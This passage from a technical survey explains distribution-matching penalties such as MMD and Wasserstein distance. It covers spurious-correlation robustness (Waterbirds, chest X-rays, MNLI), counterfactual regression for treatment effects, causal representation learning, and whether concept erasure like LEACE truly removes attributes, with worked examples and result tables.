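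To test invariance, they swapped the suffixes and counted how many predicted labels changed. The lowest rate was 1.4% with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy. The bird example would suggest this drop, since the same calculation with 30% agreement caps accuracy at 80% under exact marginal matching. Accuracy matters when comparing these rates, because a classifier that always gives the same answer never changes its prediction.

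The next experiment used real sentiment as the attribute, with star ratings as a proxy. It included one task in each causal direction:

- In the causal task, the label was whether a review had received enough helpful votes. Veitch and colleagues created the association by setting different thresholds for positive and negative reviews.
- In the anti-causal task, the label was whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. They created the association by choosing which reviews to include.

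The label and attribute again agreed 30% of the time. The test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa, then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

In both tasks, the penalty chosen according to the theorem made predictions less sensitive to these swaps. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than ordinary training did, probably because, as in the bird example, marginal matching rewards a model for using the attribute to cancel the correlation. The test is rough because swapping adjectives leaves other signs of sentiment in place, so a model could pass without being fully invariant.

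The test sets also varied in how often label and sentiment agreed. The accuracy of ordinary models fell sharply as agreement rose above the training data's 30%, and in the helpfulness task it was worse than chance at 80%. Models with the recommended penalty did better on the shifted data but somewhat worse on data like the training set, where the shortcut still worked.

The last experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "not" are a known shortcut because they are much more common in contradictions. Annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the problem is anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When λ was too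 large, the model gave the same answer for every pair, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

Kavak and colleagues later compared conditional MMD with other penalties and did not find such a large gain on MNLI. They used a smaller language model, TinyBERT, for MNLI and ResNet-18 for images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on MNLI and balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over labels) on the two image datasets. In FairFace, the task is to predict a person's labelled sex, and skin tone is the attribute.

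| Method | Waterbirds | FairFace | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.0% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Conditional MMD | 85.3% | 82.4% | 62.7% |
| CIRCE | 89.4% | 82.2% | 51.6% |
| sDISCO | 87.4% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.5% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

CIRCE, introduced in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), and Kavak and colleagues' sDISCO both penalise dependence on the attribute within each label. sDISCO checks whether examples with very different predictions also tend to have very different attributes, giving most weight to examples with similar labels. This lets it handle continuous labels, where too few examples share each exact value to be matched. Group DRO instead minimises the loss on the worst combination of label and attribute.

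Conditional MMD, CIRCE and sDISCO all aim for the same independence condition, yet their MNLI scores range from 51.6% to 76.0%. Performance evidently depends on how a method measures and enforces the condition, as well as on the condition itself. CIRCE's MNLI result also varied by about seven points between runs. For Waterbirds and FairFace, Kavak and colleagues selected models on unbiased validation data, which a user may not have.

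They also tested invariance directly on generated images of simple shapes, where they could move a shape without changing anything else. The task was to classify the shape's size, and its horizontal and vertical positions were the spurious features. A model trained the ordinary way was highly sensitive to both positions. sDISCO nearly eliminated this sensitivity when it was given both positions, and reduced it substantially when it was given only one. So conditional matching can come close to invariance in practice, although the theory does not guarantee it.

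### Reweighting before matching

Conditional matching has a practical drawback, because it splits each batch by label as well as by attribute. In the bird example, a batch of 64 contains about 29 waterbirds over water but only three over land, which gives a noisy estimate of the distance between them. Makar and colleagues avoid the split by reweighting the data until label and attribute are independent, then matching marginally. A photograph with label y and attribute z receives the weight

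u(y, z) = P(y) × P(z) / P(y, z)

In the example, each of the four combinations would make up 25% of the data if bird and background were independent. Each of the two matching combinations makes up 45%, so its weight is 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56. Each mismatched combination makes up 5%, so its weight is 0.25 / 0.05 = 5.

In the weighted data, the type of bird no longer predicts the background. A representation that records only the type of bird therefore has the same distribution over water and over land, and the 60% cap disappears. The penalty is still the squared MMD, but the similarity of two photographs now counts in proportion to the product of their weights. The classification loss uses the weights too.

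Reweighting has a cost, because a few photographs now have a large influence on the result. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which as a share of the data is

1 / (average of u²) = 1 / (0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5²) ≈ 0.36

So 1,000 weighted photographs are equivalent to about 360 from a balanced collection. In the original Waterbirds training set, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would have a weight of nearly 15, and the effective sample size would be about 25% of the actual size. Weighting still makes better use of a batch than splitting it. With a batch of 64 photographs from the bird example, the weighted penalty compares the equivalent of about 12 photographs per background.

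With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough, because the best classifier for the weighted data uses only the bird. The penalty helps when data is limited, by ruling out classifiers that depend on the background. Makar and colleagues prove that it limits the weight a linear classifier can put on the direction between the average photographs over water and over land. The best robust classifier satisfies this limit however tight it is, so the penalty reduces noise without adding bias. They also show that without reweighting, a strong enough penalty on correlated data excludes the best robust classifier.

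### The bound and the validation procedure

Makar and colleagues also prove that a small weighted MMD limits how much worse a model can perform when the association changes. If the MMD between the two weighted groups is at most τ, then

average loss on new data < average loss on balanced data + 2τ

for any new data that differ only in the mix of attributes within each label. The proof uses the loss itself as a test function. Take the loss on waterbirds and set it to zero on landbirds. If this function belongs to the class that defines the MMD, its average can differ between backgrounds by at most τ. The same is true for landbirds. New data can only shift photographs from one background to the other within each label, which adds at most τ for waterbirds and τ for landbirds.

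The bound requires the representation to determine the label exactly. Suppose instead that φ records only a guess at the type of bird, which is right 80% of the time over water and 90% over land for both types. On balanced data, the guess is "waterbird" half the time over either background, so the MMD is zero. But the error rate is 15% on this data and 20% in a collection where every bird is over water.

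The size of the bound is also hard to interpret. The functions that define MMD have norm at most 1, so if the loss has norm c, the extra term becomes 2cτ. For a deep network, c is hard to determine. The bound therefore explains why the penalty should help but does not predict accuracy on new data.

Makar and colleagues choose λ and the kernel bandwidth in two steps. They first apply the validation check described earlier, here discarding a model if a t-test on its weighted MMD in five validation folds gives a P-value below 0.05. They then choose the remaining model that performs best on the weighted validation data.

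The first step stops a model from being selected because it exploits the shortcut, but it is imperfect. A model with a real difference between groups can pass if its five estimates vary enough. The test may also reject a good model if validation uses the same upward-biased estimate of MMD² as the training penalty.

### Results on birds and chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues tested the method on their own version of Waterbirds, with gulls as waterbirds and warblers as landbirds. They trained ResNet-50 networks on data in which bird and background agreed either 50% or 90% of the time, then varied the agreement in the test data. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen waterbird a higher waterbird score than a randomly chosen landbird.

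With 90% agreement in training, the weighted MMD method had the highest average AUROC over 20 simulations, and its lead was largest when the test data differed most from the training data. In ablations, using the weights in training contributed the most, and the two-step validation helped further. Strictly applying the unweighted penalty produced a fairly stable model that performed poorly, as the theory predicts. Conditional MMD did worse than the weighted method, especially in batches of 16, where a rare label may have only one or two examples.

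The penalty also improved results when bird and background were independent in training, which supports the claim that it reduces noise. But the improvement disappeared when Makar and colleagues used all the original background images, some of which are hard to recognise as water or land.

The second test was to distinguish patients with pneumonia from those with no clinical findings in CheXpert chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute. Makar and colleagues removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the balanced test data, half the patients of each sex had pneumonia. The table gives AUROC with standard errors over five simulations.

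| Method | Same association as training | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 (0.063) | 0.62 (0.066) |
| Weights only | 0.86 (0.010) | 0.69 (0.019) |
| Unweighted MMD | 0.75 (0.033) | 0.70 (0.013) |
| Conditional MMD | 0.73 (0.050) | 0.71 (0.024) |
| Weighted MMD | 0.85 (0.007) | 0.75 (0.006) |

Weighted MMD did best on the balanced data, six points above weighting alone. The comparison with ordinary training is less informative because that baseline was weak. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the data with the training association, where predicting from the patient's sex alone would give about 0.86, since women make up 75% of pneumonia patients but under 4% of healthy patients.

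The weighted method also did not remove the shortcut completely. If a model's scores did not depend on sex among patients with the same diagnosis, its AUROC would be the same in both columns. Weighted MMD lost ten points, while conditional MMD lost only two, although its larger standard errors make that figure uncertain. Makar and colleagues acknowledge that their models still depend somewhat on features related to the attribute. However, Makar and D'Amour report that methods designed for robustness, including weighted MMD, sometimes equalise predictions within each diagnosis better than penalties designed to do so directly.

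Conditional matching and reweighting both require the training data to contain every combination of label and attribute. The harder version of Waterbirds has no waterbirds on land backgrounds, so conditional matching has no second group of waterbirds to compare with the first, and reweighting would have to give the missing combination an infinite weight. Kavak and colleagues argue that no method can separate bird from background in such data without further guidance.

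## What does matching do when the groups are treated and untreated people?

Researchers also use matching penalties to estimate the effects of treatments such as drugs or job training. The groups are people who did and did not receive the treatment, and the label is an outcome such as blood pressure or income. Matching can make these estimates more precise, but it can also bias them, because the model often needs the features that differ between the groups.

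Suppose doctors prescribe a drug mostly to older patients. Age also affects health, so it is a confounder, and simply comparing treated and untreated patients mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age.

Each person has two potential outcomes, Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it, but the data only ever contain one of them. The aim is to estimate the average effect for people with characteristics x:

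τ(x) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X = x]

Two assumptions make this possible without an experiment. The first is that X includes every confounder. The second, called overlap, is that people with any given characteristics have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. A researcher can then train one model on treated people and another on untreated people, and subtract their predictions. But if few young patients took the drug, the first model has little data on young people. As in domain adaptation, each model trains on one group and must also predict for the other.

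### Counterfactual regression

*Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016) proposed making the representations of the treated and untreated groups similar. *Estimating individual treatment effect* (Shalit, Johansson and Sontag, 2016) developed the idea into counterfactual regression (CFR). A shared network computes φ(X), and two separate final layers, or heads, predict the outcome with treatment (h₁) and without it (h₀). Each person's record updates only one of the heads, h₁ if the person was treated and h₀ if not. An earlier design had a single head that received the treatment as an extra input, but that input could lose its influence among the many coordinates of φ(X).

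Training minimises

average of w · (h_T(φ(X)) − Y)² + λ · D( P(φ(X) | T = 1), P(φ(X) | T = 0) )

T is 1 for treated people and 0 for the others, and the weights w make the two groups count equally. D is either the Wasserstein-1 distance or MMD. Shalit and colleagues also normalise φ(X) to keep it from shrinking. With λ = 0, the network is called TARNet.

### The error bound

The method comes from a bound similar to the one for domain adaptation:

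effect error ≤ 2 × (L₁ + L₀ + B · D − 2σ²)

- **Effect error** is the average squared difference between the estimated and true effects, τ(x), over the whole population.
- **L₁ and L₀** are the squared prediction errors of the two heads, each on the people who received the corresponding treatment. Ordinary held-out data are enough to estimate them.
- **D** is the IPM between the two groups' representations. In a randomised trial it is zero, because treatment does not depend on X.
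- **B** is a constant that depends on how sharply the expected loss varies with φ(X). Dividing the loss by B must give a function in the IPM's class.
- **σ²** is a lower limit on the random variation in outcomes. This variation adds to L₁ and L₀ but not to the error in the average effect, so the bound subtracts it.

The treated head's error on untreated people cannot be measured from the data. But the expected loss is a function of φ(X), so its average can differ between the two groups by at most B · D. The same argument applies to the other head. The factor of 2 appears because the error in the estimated effect is the difference between the two heads' errors, and the square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the squares.

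Unlike the domain adaptation bound, this bound has no term for the best joint error, which requires target labels. It instead assumes that X includes all confounders and that φ is invertible. (φ must also be twice differentiable.) If φ is invertible, people with the same vector have the same characteristics, so their expected outcome under a given treatment is the same in both groups. Otherwise, people with different characteristics can share a vector, and the mix of those people can differ between the groups.

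An invertible φ preserves all the information in X, so the distribution of φ(X) can match exactly across the two groups only if the distribution of X already does. φ can still lower D by, for example, dividing age by ten, but the loss then changes ten times as fast with φ(X), and B · D stays the same. Shalit and colleagues cannot compute B for most IPMs, so they treat it as part of λ. Their training objective also does not require φ to be invertible.

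### Results with and without the penalty

Shalit and colleagues tested the penalties on two datasets. IHDP is based on a randomised trial of specialist home visits for infants. Its creator removed a biased subset of the treated families, leaving 139 treated and 608 untreated children, and simulated the outcomes so that the true effects are known. Jobs combines a randomised trial of job training with 2,490 untreated people from a survey. The true individual effects are unknown in Jobs, so the tests use only people from the trial. Policy risk is the average loss from giving training only to people whom the model expects to benefit.

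The table shows errors on new people, with standard errors where they are not close to zero. Lower is better.

| Method | IHDP: individual effects | IHDP: average effect | Jobs: policy risk | Jobs: average effect on the treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear models | 2.5 ± 0.1 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.08 ± 0.03 |
| TARNet (no penalty) | 0.95 | 0.28 ± 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| CFR with MMD | 0.78 | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.08 ± 0.03 |
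| CFR with Wasserstein | 0.76 | 0.27 ± 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.09 ± 0.03 |

On IHDP, the penalties reduced the error in individual effects by about a fifth, and the gain persisted when Shalit and colleagues made the groups more unequal. But the unpenalised network already achieved most of the improvement over linear models. The penalties made little difference to the error in the average effect, and on Jobs the differences were within the margin of error. MMD did almost as well as the Wasserstein distance on individual effects, even though it used only a linear kernel.

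### When balancing discards a confounder

A small example shows how balancing can go wrong. Suppose a treatment raises everyone's outcome by 1, being old raises it by 2, and nothing else affects it.

| Patients | Share of treated group | Share of untreated group | Outcome if treated | Outcome if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 20% | 3 | 2 |
| Young | 20% | 80% | 1 | 0 |

Comparing patients of the same age gives the correct effect, 1. If φ discards age, it matches the groups perfectly, but each head can then predict only its group's average outcome. These averages are 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 for treated patients and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4 for untreated ones, so the estimated effect is 2.2 for every patient.

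Discarding age raises the task loss, because each head's squared error rises from 0 to 0.64. If φ keeps age and records it as 0 or 1, the Wasserstein distance between the groups is 0.6. Discarding age therefore lowers the training objective when λ exceeds 0.64 / 0.6, or about 1.07.

The example also shows why the bound requires invertibility. If 90% of treated and 10% of untreated patients were old, the estimate without age would be 2.6, a squared error of 2.56. The two heads would each have a squared error of 0.36 and D would be zero, so the formula would cap the effect error at 2 × (0.36 + 0.36) = 1.44, which is below the actual error.

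In Waterbirds, the background differs between the groups, and a robust classifier should ignore it. Age differs between treated and untreated people, but an accurate estimate of the treatment effect must take it into account. A penalty on D treats both features the same way.

Not every difference between the groups is a confounder. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, distinguish four kinds of feature:

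| Feature | Example | Influences treatment | Influences outcome | Result of discarding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | An irrelevant measurement | no | no | No harm |
| Instrument | A clinic that prescribes the drug unusually often | yes | only through treatment | No bias, and better overlap |
| Outcome predictor | A genetic risk unknown to doctors | no | yes | Less individual estimates, but no bias |
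| Confounder | Age | yes | yes | Biased estimates |

The penalty acts on both instruments and confounders, because both differ between the groups. Only the task loss can distinguish them, and it may be too weak to keep a confounder in the representation. *Counterfactual Representation Learning with Balancing Weights* (2020) warns that a moderately predictive feature may disappear from the representation because it is highly imbalanced. In a study of job training, motivation could easily be such a feature. *Learning Overlapping Representations for the Estimation of Individualized Treatment Effects* (2020) points out that motivation confounds the effect because it predicts job outcomes.

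### Bounding the bias

Melnychuk and colleagues call the bias that φ itself creates representation-induced confounding bias. After training, their method estimates how large this bias could be by comparing each person's odds of treatment given all of X with the odds given only φ(X). The largest factor by which these odds differ, Γ, limits how much the mix of people mapped to the same vector can differ between the treated and untreated groups. Researchers can estimate Γ here because the data include the features that φ discarded, whereas in studies of unmeasured confounders they have to guess it.

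If half of all patients in the example receive the treatment, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for old patients and 1 to 4 for young ones. A representation without age gives everyone odds of 1 to 1, so Γ is 4. Applying the method's formulas to the two groups' outcomes then puts the effect between 1 and 2.5. The true effect is 1, at the lower end of the range. The whole range is above zero, so a doctor could still conclude that the treatment raises the outcome. The range can be wider than necessary, because Γ also grows when φ discards an instrument, even though discarding it causes no bias.

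Melnychuk and colleagues compared how often different networks chose the wrong treatment on two datasets, IHDP and HC-MNIST. In HC-MNIST, the covariates are images of handwritten digits, and the treatments and outcomes are simulated.

| Method | IHDP | HC-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| TARNet (no penalty) | 2.9% | 11.0% |
| CFR, MMD, λ = 0.1 | 2.0% | 11.7% |
| CFR, MMD, λ = 0.5 | 2.2% | 12.9% |
| CFR, Wasserstein, λ = 1 | 1.8% | 31.2% |
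| CFR, Wasserstein, λ = 2 | 2.1% | 31.8% |
| Causal forest (no neural network) | 6.3% | 17.7% |

Every penalty helped on IHDP, but none did on HC-MNIST, where the Wasserstein penalties almost tripled the error rate. These figures are for representations with 25 and 78 coordinates. The bounds allow a more cautious policy that makes a decision only when the whole range is above or below zero. On HC-MNIST, this policy reduced the error rate of the Wasserstein network with λ = 1 to about 20% of the decisions it still made. But on IHDP, using the bounds raised the error rate of the network with the stronger MMD penalty from 2.2% to 5.6%.

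### When balancing helps

Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, trace the penalties' opposite results on the two datasets to an implicit assumption that outcomes and effects vary little where overlap is poor. The task loss spreads out people whose outcomes differ, while the penalty pulls together regions where one group is rare, so the two are compatible only if this assumption holds. Instruments satisfy it because they reduce overlap without changing outcomes. They consider the assumption reasonable for IHDP but not, in general, for their other datasets, and advise against balancing unless there is reason to believe it. *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) makes the same assumption explicitly, by favouring simpler models of the effect where overlap is poor.

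Melnychuk and colleagues prefer to correct for confounding outside the representation. They first train a network to obtain φ, then estimate outcomes and treatment probabilities from the full X. A final model predicts the effect from φ(X), using those estimates to correct for differences between the groups. If φ discarded age in the example, this procedure could not estimate how the effect varies with age, but it would still recover the average effect of 1, provided the other estimates were accurate.

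On 77 simulated datasets from a 2016 competition, one version of this correction improved individual effect estimates in 72.5% of runs for CFR with MMD, 74.6% for CFR with Wasserstein, and 68.6% for TARNet, which has no balancing penalty. Because the correction also helped without balancing, these percentages alone do not show that the penalty was harmful.

Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, give an exact formula for the bias that φ causes in the average effect on treated people:

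bias = average over untreated people of Cov( m₀(X), r(X) | φ(X) )

Here m₀(X) is the expected outcome without treatment, and r(X) is how many times more common people with characteristics X are in the treated group than in the untreated group. The covariance is taken over untreated people with the same vector. In the age example, old patients have m₀ = 2 and r = 0.8/0.2 = 4, and young patients have m₀ = 0 and r = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Without age in φ, the covariance is 0.2 × 2 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.2, which equals the gap between 2.2 and 1. Discarding the clinic, an instrument, would add nothing to this gap as long as the clinic were unrelated to m₀ among patients with the same vector.

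The bias is zero if φ preserves either the prognostic score m₀ or the propensity score, which is the probability of treatment. It is also zero for some representations between these two extremes. Clivio and colleagues prove that every representation has at least as much overlap as X, by a measure closely tied to the variance of the best estimators. But a representation with perfect overlap usually loses information about confounders. In a model with normally distributed covariates and linear representations, the prognostic score has the best overlap among the unbiased representations they study.

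That advantage depends on estimating the prognostic score well. In simulations with 500 people, 1,000 covariates and poor overlap, adjusting for an estimated prognostic score reduced a regression estimator's error from 1.26 to 0.89 when the outcome model was suitable. When the outcome model was unsuitable, the same adjustment reduced the error only from 5.16 to 4.86, while adjusting for an estimated propensity score reduced it to 1.62.

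### Separating stable features without discarding the rest

A representation can also keep the features that differ between groups in separate coordinates and match only the remaining coordinates. Causal representation learning studies when this is possible. It assumes that unobserved variables z, called latents, generate each input through a function, x = g(z), and examines when an encoder can recover the latents. An identifiability result is a theorem that guarantees recovery up to some stated ambiguity.

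*Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances* (Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang, 2023) proves such results for unlabelled data from several domains. In its example, the style of written letters has the same distribution in every domain but their colour does not. The learner trains an autoencoder that must reconstruct every input exactly, while a chosen subset of its latent coordinates must have the same distribution in all domains. If no solution exists, the learner makes the subset smaller. Exact reconstruction forces the encoder to keep the unstable latents somewhere, as invertibility does in the CFR bound.

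The simplest proof has two stages. First, if g is a polynomial that satisfies a rank condition and the decoder is a polynomial of the same degree, reconstruction alone ensures that each learned coordinate is a weighted sum of the true latents plus a constant. Second, matching removes the unstable latents from the chosen coordinates. The proof assumes that unstable latents never influence stable ones, that each new domain changes the random noise in exactly one unstable latent, and that every unstable latent changes at least once. If a chosen coordinate put weight on the noise that changed, its distribution would change too, so matching forces that weight to be zero.

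When several latents change together, their effects can cancel. For example, let two independent, normally distributed latents have variances 1 and 3 in one domain and 3 and 1 in another. Both are unstable, but their sum has variance 4 in both domains, so even an exact distance of zero would not reveal the change. Ahuja and colleagues rule out such coincidences by assuming many domains with randomly chosen variances. For d latents and a failure probability of δ, their theorem requires more than

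log(d/δ) / log(1 / (1 − 1/(2d)))

interventions for each unstable latent. With ten latents and δ = 5%, that is 104 interventions each, or several hundred to a thousand domains if most latents are unstable. The datasets in DomainBed have between three and six domains.

Another result requires only that each stable latent have the same lowest and highest values in every domain. It holds even when the relationships between latents vary from one example to the next, but it needs many more domains, and the joint range of the latents must differ enough between them.

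These theorems separate the stable latents from the unstable ones, but they do not separate the stable latents from one another. If two stable latents are independent and both N(0,1) in every domain, rotating them gives two new coordinates with the same distribution. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) proves more generally that invariance cannot identify causal latents without additional assumptions. Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, need only one dataset. They look for coordinates where the possible values of each do not depend on the values of the others, which identifies the features under suitable conditions.

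A feature can also be stable without being relevant to the label. If two websites have the same mix of bird photographs, the background is as stable as the bird. Age, by contrast, would count as unstable if the treated and untreated groups were the domains. The autoencoder would keep age in the unmatched coordinates, where a model of the outcome could still use it.

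## Is the feature erased from a pretrained representation, or only unused?

Researchers who train new probes on finished representations often find that a penalty has weakened a feature without erasing it. This may not matter for robustness, because a model is also protected if its final layer ignores the feature.

### What a failed probe proves

Preventing every probe from predicting the group requires the groups' distributions to match exactly, but linear probes can be blocked with a weaker condition. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing concepts from representations, proves that linear probes do no better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same mean vector. The result holds for linear probes trained with any convex loss, such as cross-entropy.

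One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality to show that no linear probe beats a constant guess when the two groups have equal means. With a convex loss, a probe's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If the means are equal, the probe gives both the same score, so guessing that score for every vector does at least as well as the probe. For the other half, if a constant guess is the best linear probe under cross-entropy, then no small change to the probe's weights can reduce the loss, which requires the means to be equal.

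An MMD penalty with a linear kernel compares only means, so even a value of exactly zero guarantees only that linear probes will fail. In the earlier example of N(0,1) and N(0,4), a nonlinear probe was still right 66% of the time. The network's next layer can also turn the remaining difference into a difference in means, which a linear probe can detect. If that layer replaces negative numbers with zero, as many networks do, the two means become about 0.4 and 0.8. For deep networks, *LEACE* therefore adds concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn.

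Matching at the last layer implies nothing about earlier layers. Anything computed from φ(X) alone contains no more information about the background than φ(X) does. But the layers before φ may still contain all the information about the background, and a probe attached there can find it.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE edits a finished representation without retraining the network. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that correlates with the attribute, and then undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that equalise the group means, this one moves the vectors the smallest average squared distance.

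The earlier example, in which bird and background agree in 90% of photographs, shows what remains. Suppose φ(X) consists of two numbers, b and c. The first is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the second is 1 for water and −1 for land. LEACE leaves only the combination b − 0.8c:

| Photograph | Share of data | b − 0.8c |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 45% | 0.2 |
| Landbird over water | 5% | −1.8 |
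| Waterbird over land | 5% | 1.8 |
| Landbird over land | 45% | −0.2 |

The average value is zero for both backgrounds, so logistic regression learns nothing about the background. But each combination has its own value, so a nonlinear probe can recover the background perfectly. Even a cutoff at zero identifies it 90% of the time. Logistic regression does not find this cutoff because the other 10% of photographs lie nine times as far from zero, so the loss from misclassifying them cancels the gain from classifying the rest correctly.

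The edit also makes the birds harder to tell apart. In 90% of photographs, the remaining number is only 0.2 from the cutoff between waterbirds and landbirds, compared with 1 for the original b, so a little noise would now cause mistakes.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. When label and attribute are correlated, the attribute groups can have equal means both overall and within each label only if the two labels also have equal means. In that case, no linear signal remains for the task. The paper's alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the means only within each label. In the example, it would remove c and keep b.

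LEACE was tested on representations from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For all four models, the attribute remained detectable among images with the same label. A second test used chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube. After LEACE, probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe applied to all patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. The result across all patients therefore makes the erasure look more successful than it was. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers lost under LEACE, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

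### New probes recover what training hid

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) is the classic warning about adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg trained text classifiers together with an adversary that tried to predict the writer's demographic attributes from the representation. Across several tasks, attributes and datasets, the adversary's accuracy on development data fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards to predict the same attributes from the finished representations was substantially more accurate on the same data.

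This is likely because the adversary has to adapt to a representation that changes at every training step, whereas a new probe can train on a fixed one for as long as necessary. The adversary may therefore fail even when the representation still contains the information.

The LAFTR results described earlier follow the same pattern. Deka and Sutherland also recovered the sensitive attribute with 100% accuracy from the representations of FCRL, the method with the highest fairness score in their transfer test. This suggests that classifiers can treat groups fairly even when the representation fully reveals group membership.

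MMD penalties have had mixed results in such tests. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) added one to an autoencoder. On one dataset, both linear and nonlinear probes could detect the sensitive attribute without the penalty. Once it was added, only a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did better than chance, so testing with logistic regression alone would have wrongly suggested that the attribute was gone.

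Recent work still relies on linear probes. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trains a model for tabular data against an adversary. With a penalty weight of 25, this lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for the sensitive attribute from 0.746 on the ordinary model's representation to 0.542, where 0.5 is chance. Performance on the label fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, but that was with a penalty weight of 0.7. The two results therefore come from different models, and a single model may not achieve both.

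In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran the largest search for hidden attributes. They used automated machine learning, which tries many kinds of classifier and settings, and ran it 110,000 times on representations that were supposed to be fair. They concluded that methods have serious problems removing sensitive information when their representations are deterministic and unquantised, meaning that they involve no random noise or rounding. In such representations, a tiny difference in one coordinate can preserve an attribute while barely affecting a penalty that depends on scale.

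### Removing the background from pretrained image models

Many users start with a representation that someone else has trained. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) asked whether they could remove the Waterbirds background from pretrained ResNet-50, RegNetY and DINOv2 representations. They kept each network frozen and trained only linear classifiers on its output.

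They first looked for individual coordinates that record the background. Using outlines of the birds, they measured how strongly each coordinate responded to pixels inside and outside the bird, then kept the coordinates that depended most on the bird. This helped with ResNet-50 and RegNetY but made DINOv2 worse, probably because each of its coordinates mixes bird and background. Selecting coordinates worked much worse when they randomly rotated the ResNet-50 representation first, so the separation of bird from background in that network depends partly on its particular coordinates.

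Removing individual coordinates therefore did not delete the background information, even though the background of every photograph was known. But linear classifiers could predict both bird and background well, which suggested that a linear transformation might separate them. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder that splits each vector into three parts: one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background, and one for everything else. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the original vector from all three.

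The training loss also penalises dependence between the bird part and the background part, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure. For a representation and a two-group attribute, HSIC is proportional to the squared MMD between the groups. As in Makar and colleagues' method, the penalty needs balanced data, so Darbinyan and colleagues repeated photographs of the rarer bird and background combinations until all four were equally common.

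The table gives test results for linear classifiers on ResNet-50 representations.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| 100 coordinates that depend most on the bird | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| Bird part, 20 principal components | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| Full representation, trained on balanced backgrounds | 92.3% | 82.9% |

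Principal components are the directions in which the vectors vary most. Keeping 20 of them improved the result, but keeping all of them made no difference. This fits Darbinyan and colleagues' expectation that the encoder shrinks the background directions. A classifier can still use those directions after they shrink, so they have to be dropped to prevent it. Applying the same reduction to the original representation lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%, because the directions in which that representation varies most usually include the background.

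The last row is the benchmark for what a linear classifier could achieve, which Darbinyan and colleagues obtained by training one on four-fifths of the balanced test set and testing it on the rest. The autoencoder came close to this figure but did not exceed it. A linear classifier on top of a linear encoder is still a linear classifier of the original vector, so the encoder helped mainly by leading training to a better one. The table measures robustness, not whether a probe could still detect the background in the bird part.

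In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) build a similar split into the network's training. A learned mask assigns every coordinate to either a "fair" or a "sensitive" space, and only the fair space reaches the final layer. Training lowers the HSIC between the fair space and the attribute but raises it for the sensitive space, so that information about the attribute can be stored there instead. Their theorem bounds how much the average outputs of a linear final layer can differ between groups. Like equal means, this bound does not rule out that a nonlinear probe could recover the attribute.

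### Adding layers to a frozen model

Two methods from 2025 leave the pretrained network unchanged and transform its output. In *Invariant Representations via Wasserstein Correlation Maximization*, Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025) train a small network on top of a frozen model so that the resulting representation is insensitive to chosen changes, such as rotating the image.

Wasserstein correlation measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. It is the Wasserstein distance between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent, divided by a normalising term. This method pairs each original input with the representation of a randomly changed copy and maximises the correlation between them, whereas a matching penalty minimises a Wasserstein distance. The correlation is highest when the input almost determines the representation, so training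 brings the representations of an image's changed copies together and keeps those of different images apart.

They added three-layer networks to two frozen models and tested them on STL10, a collection of everyday photographs. They compared these with a network of the same size trained directly to classify the frozen model's output.

| Frozen model and test images | Direct classifier | Linear classifier on the invariant representation |
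|---|---|---|
| SwAV, original | 94.3% | 86.9% |
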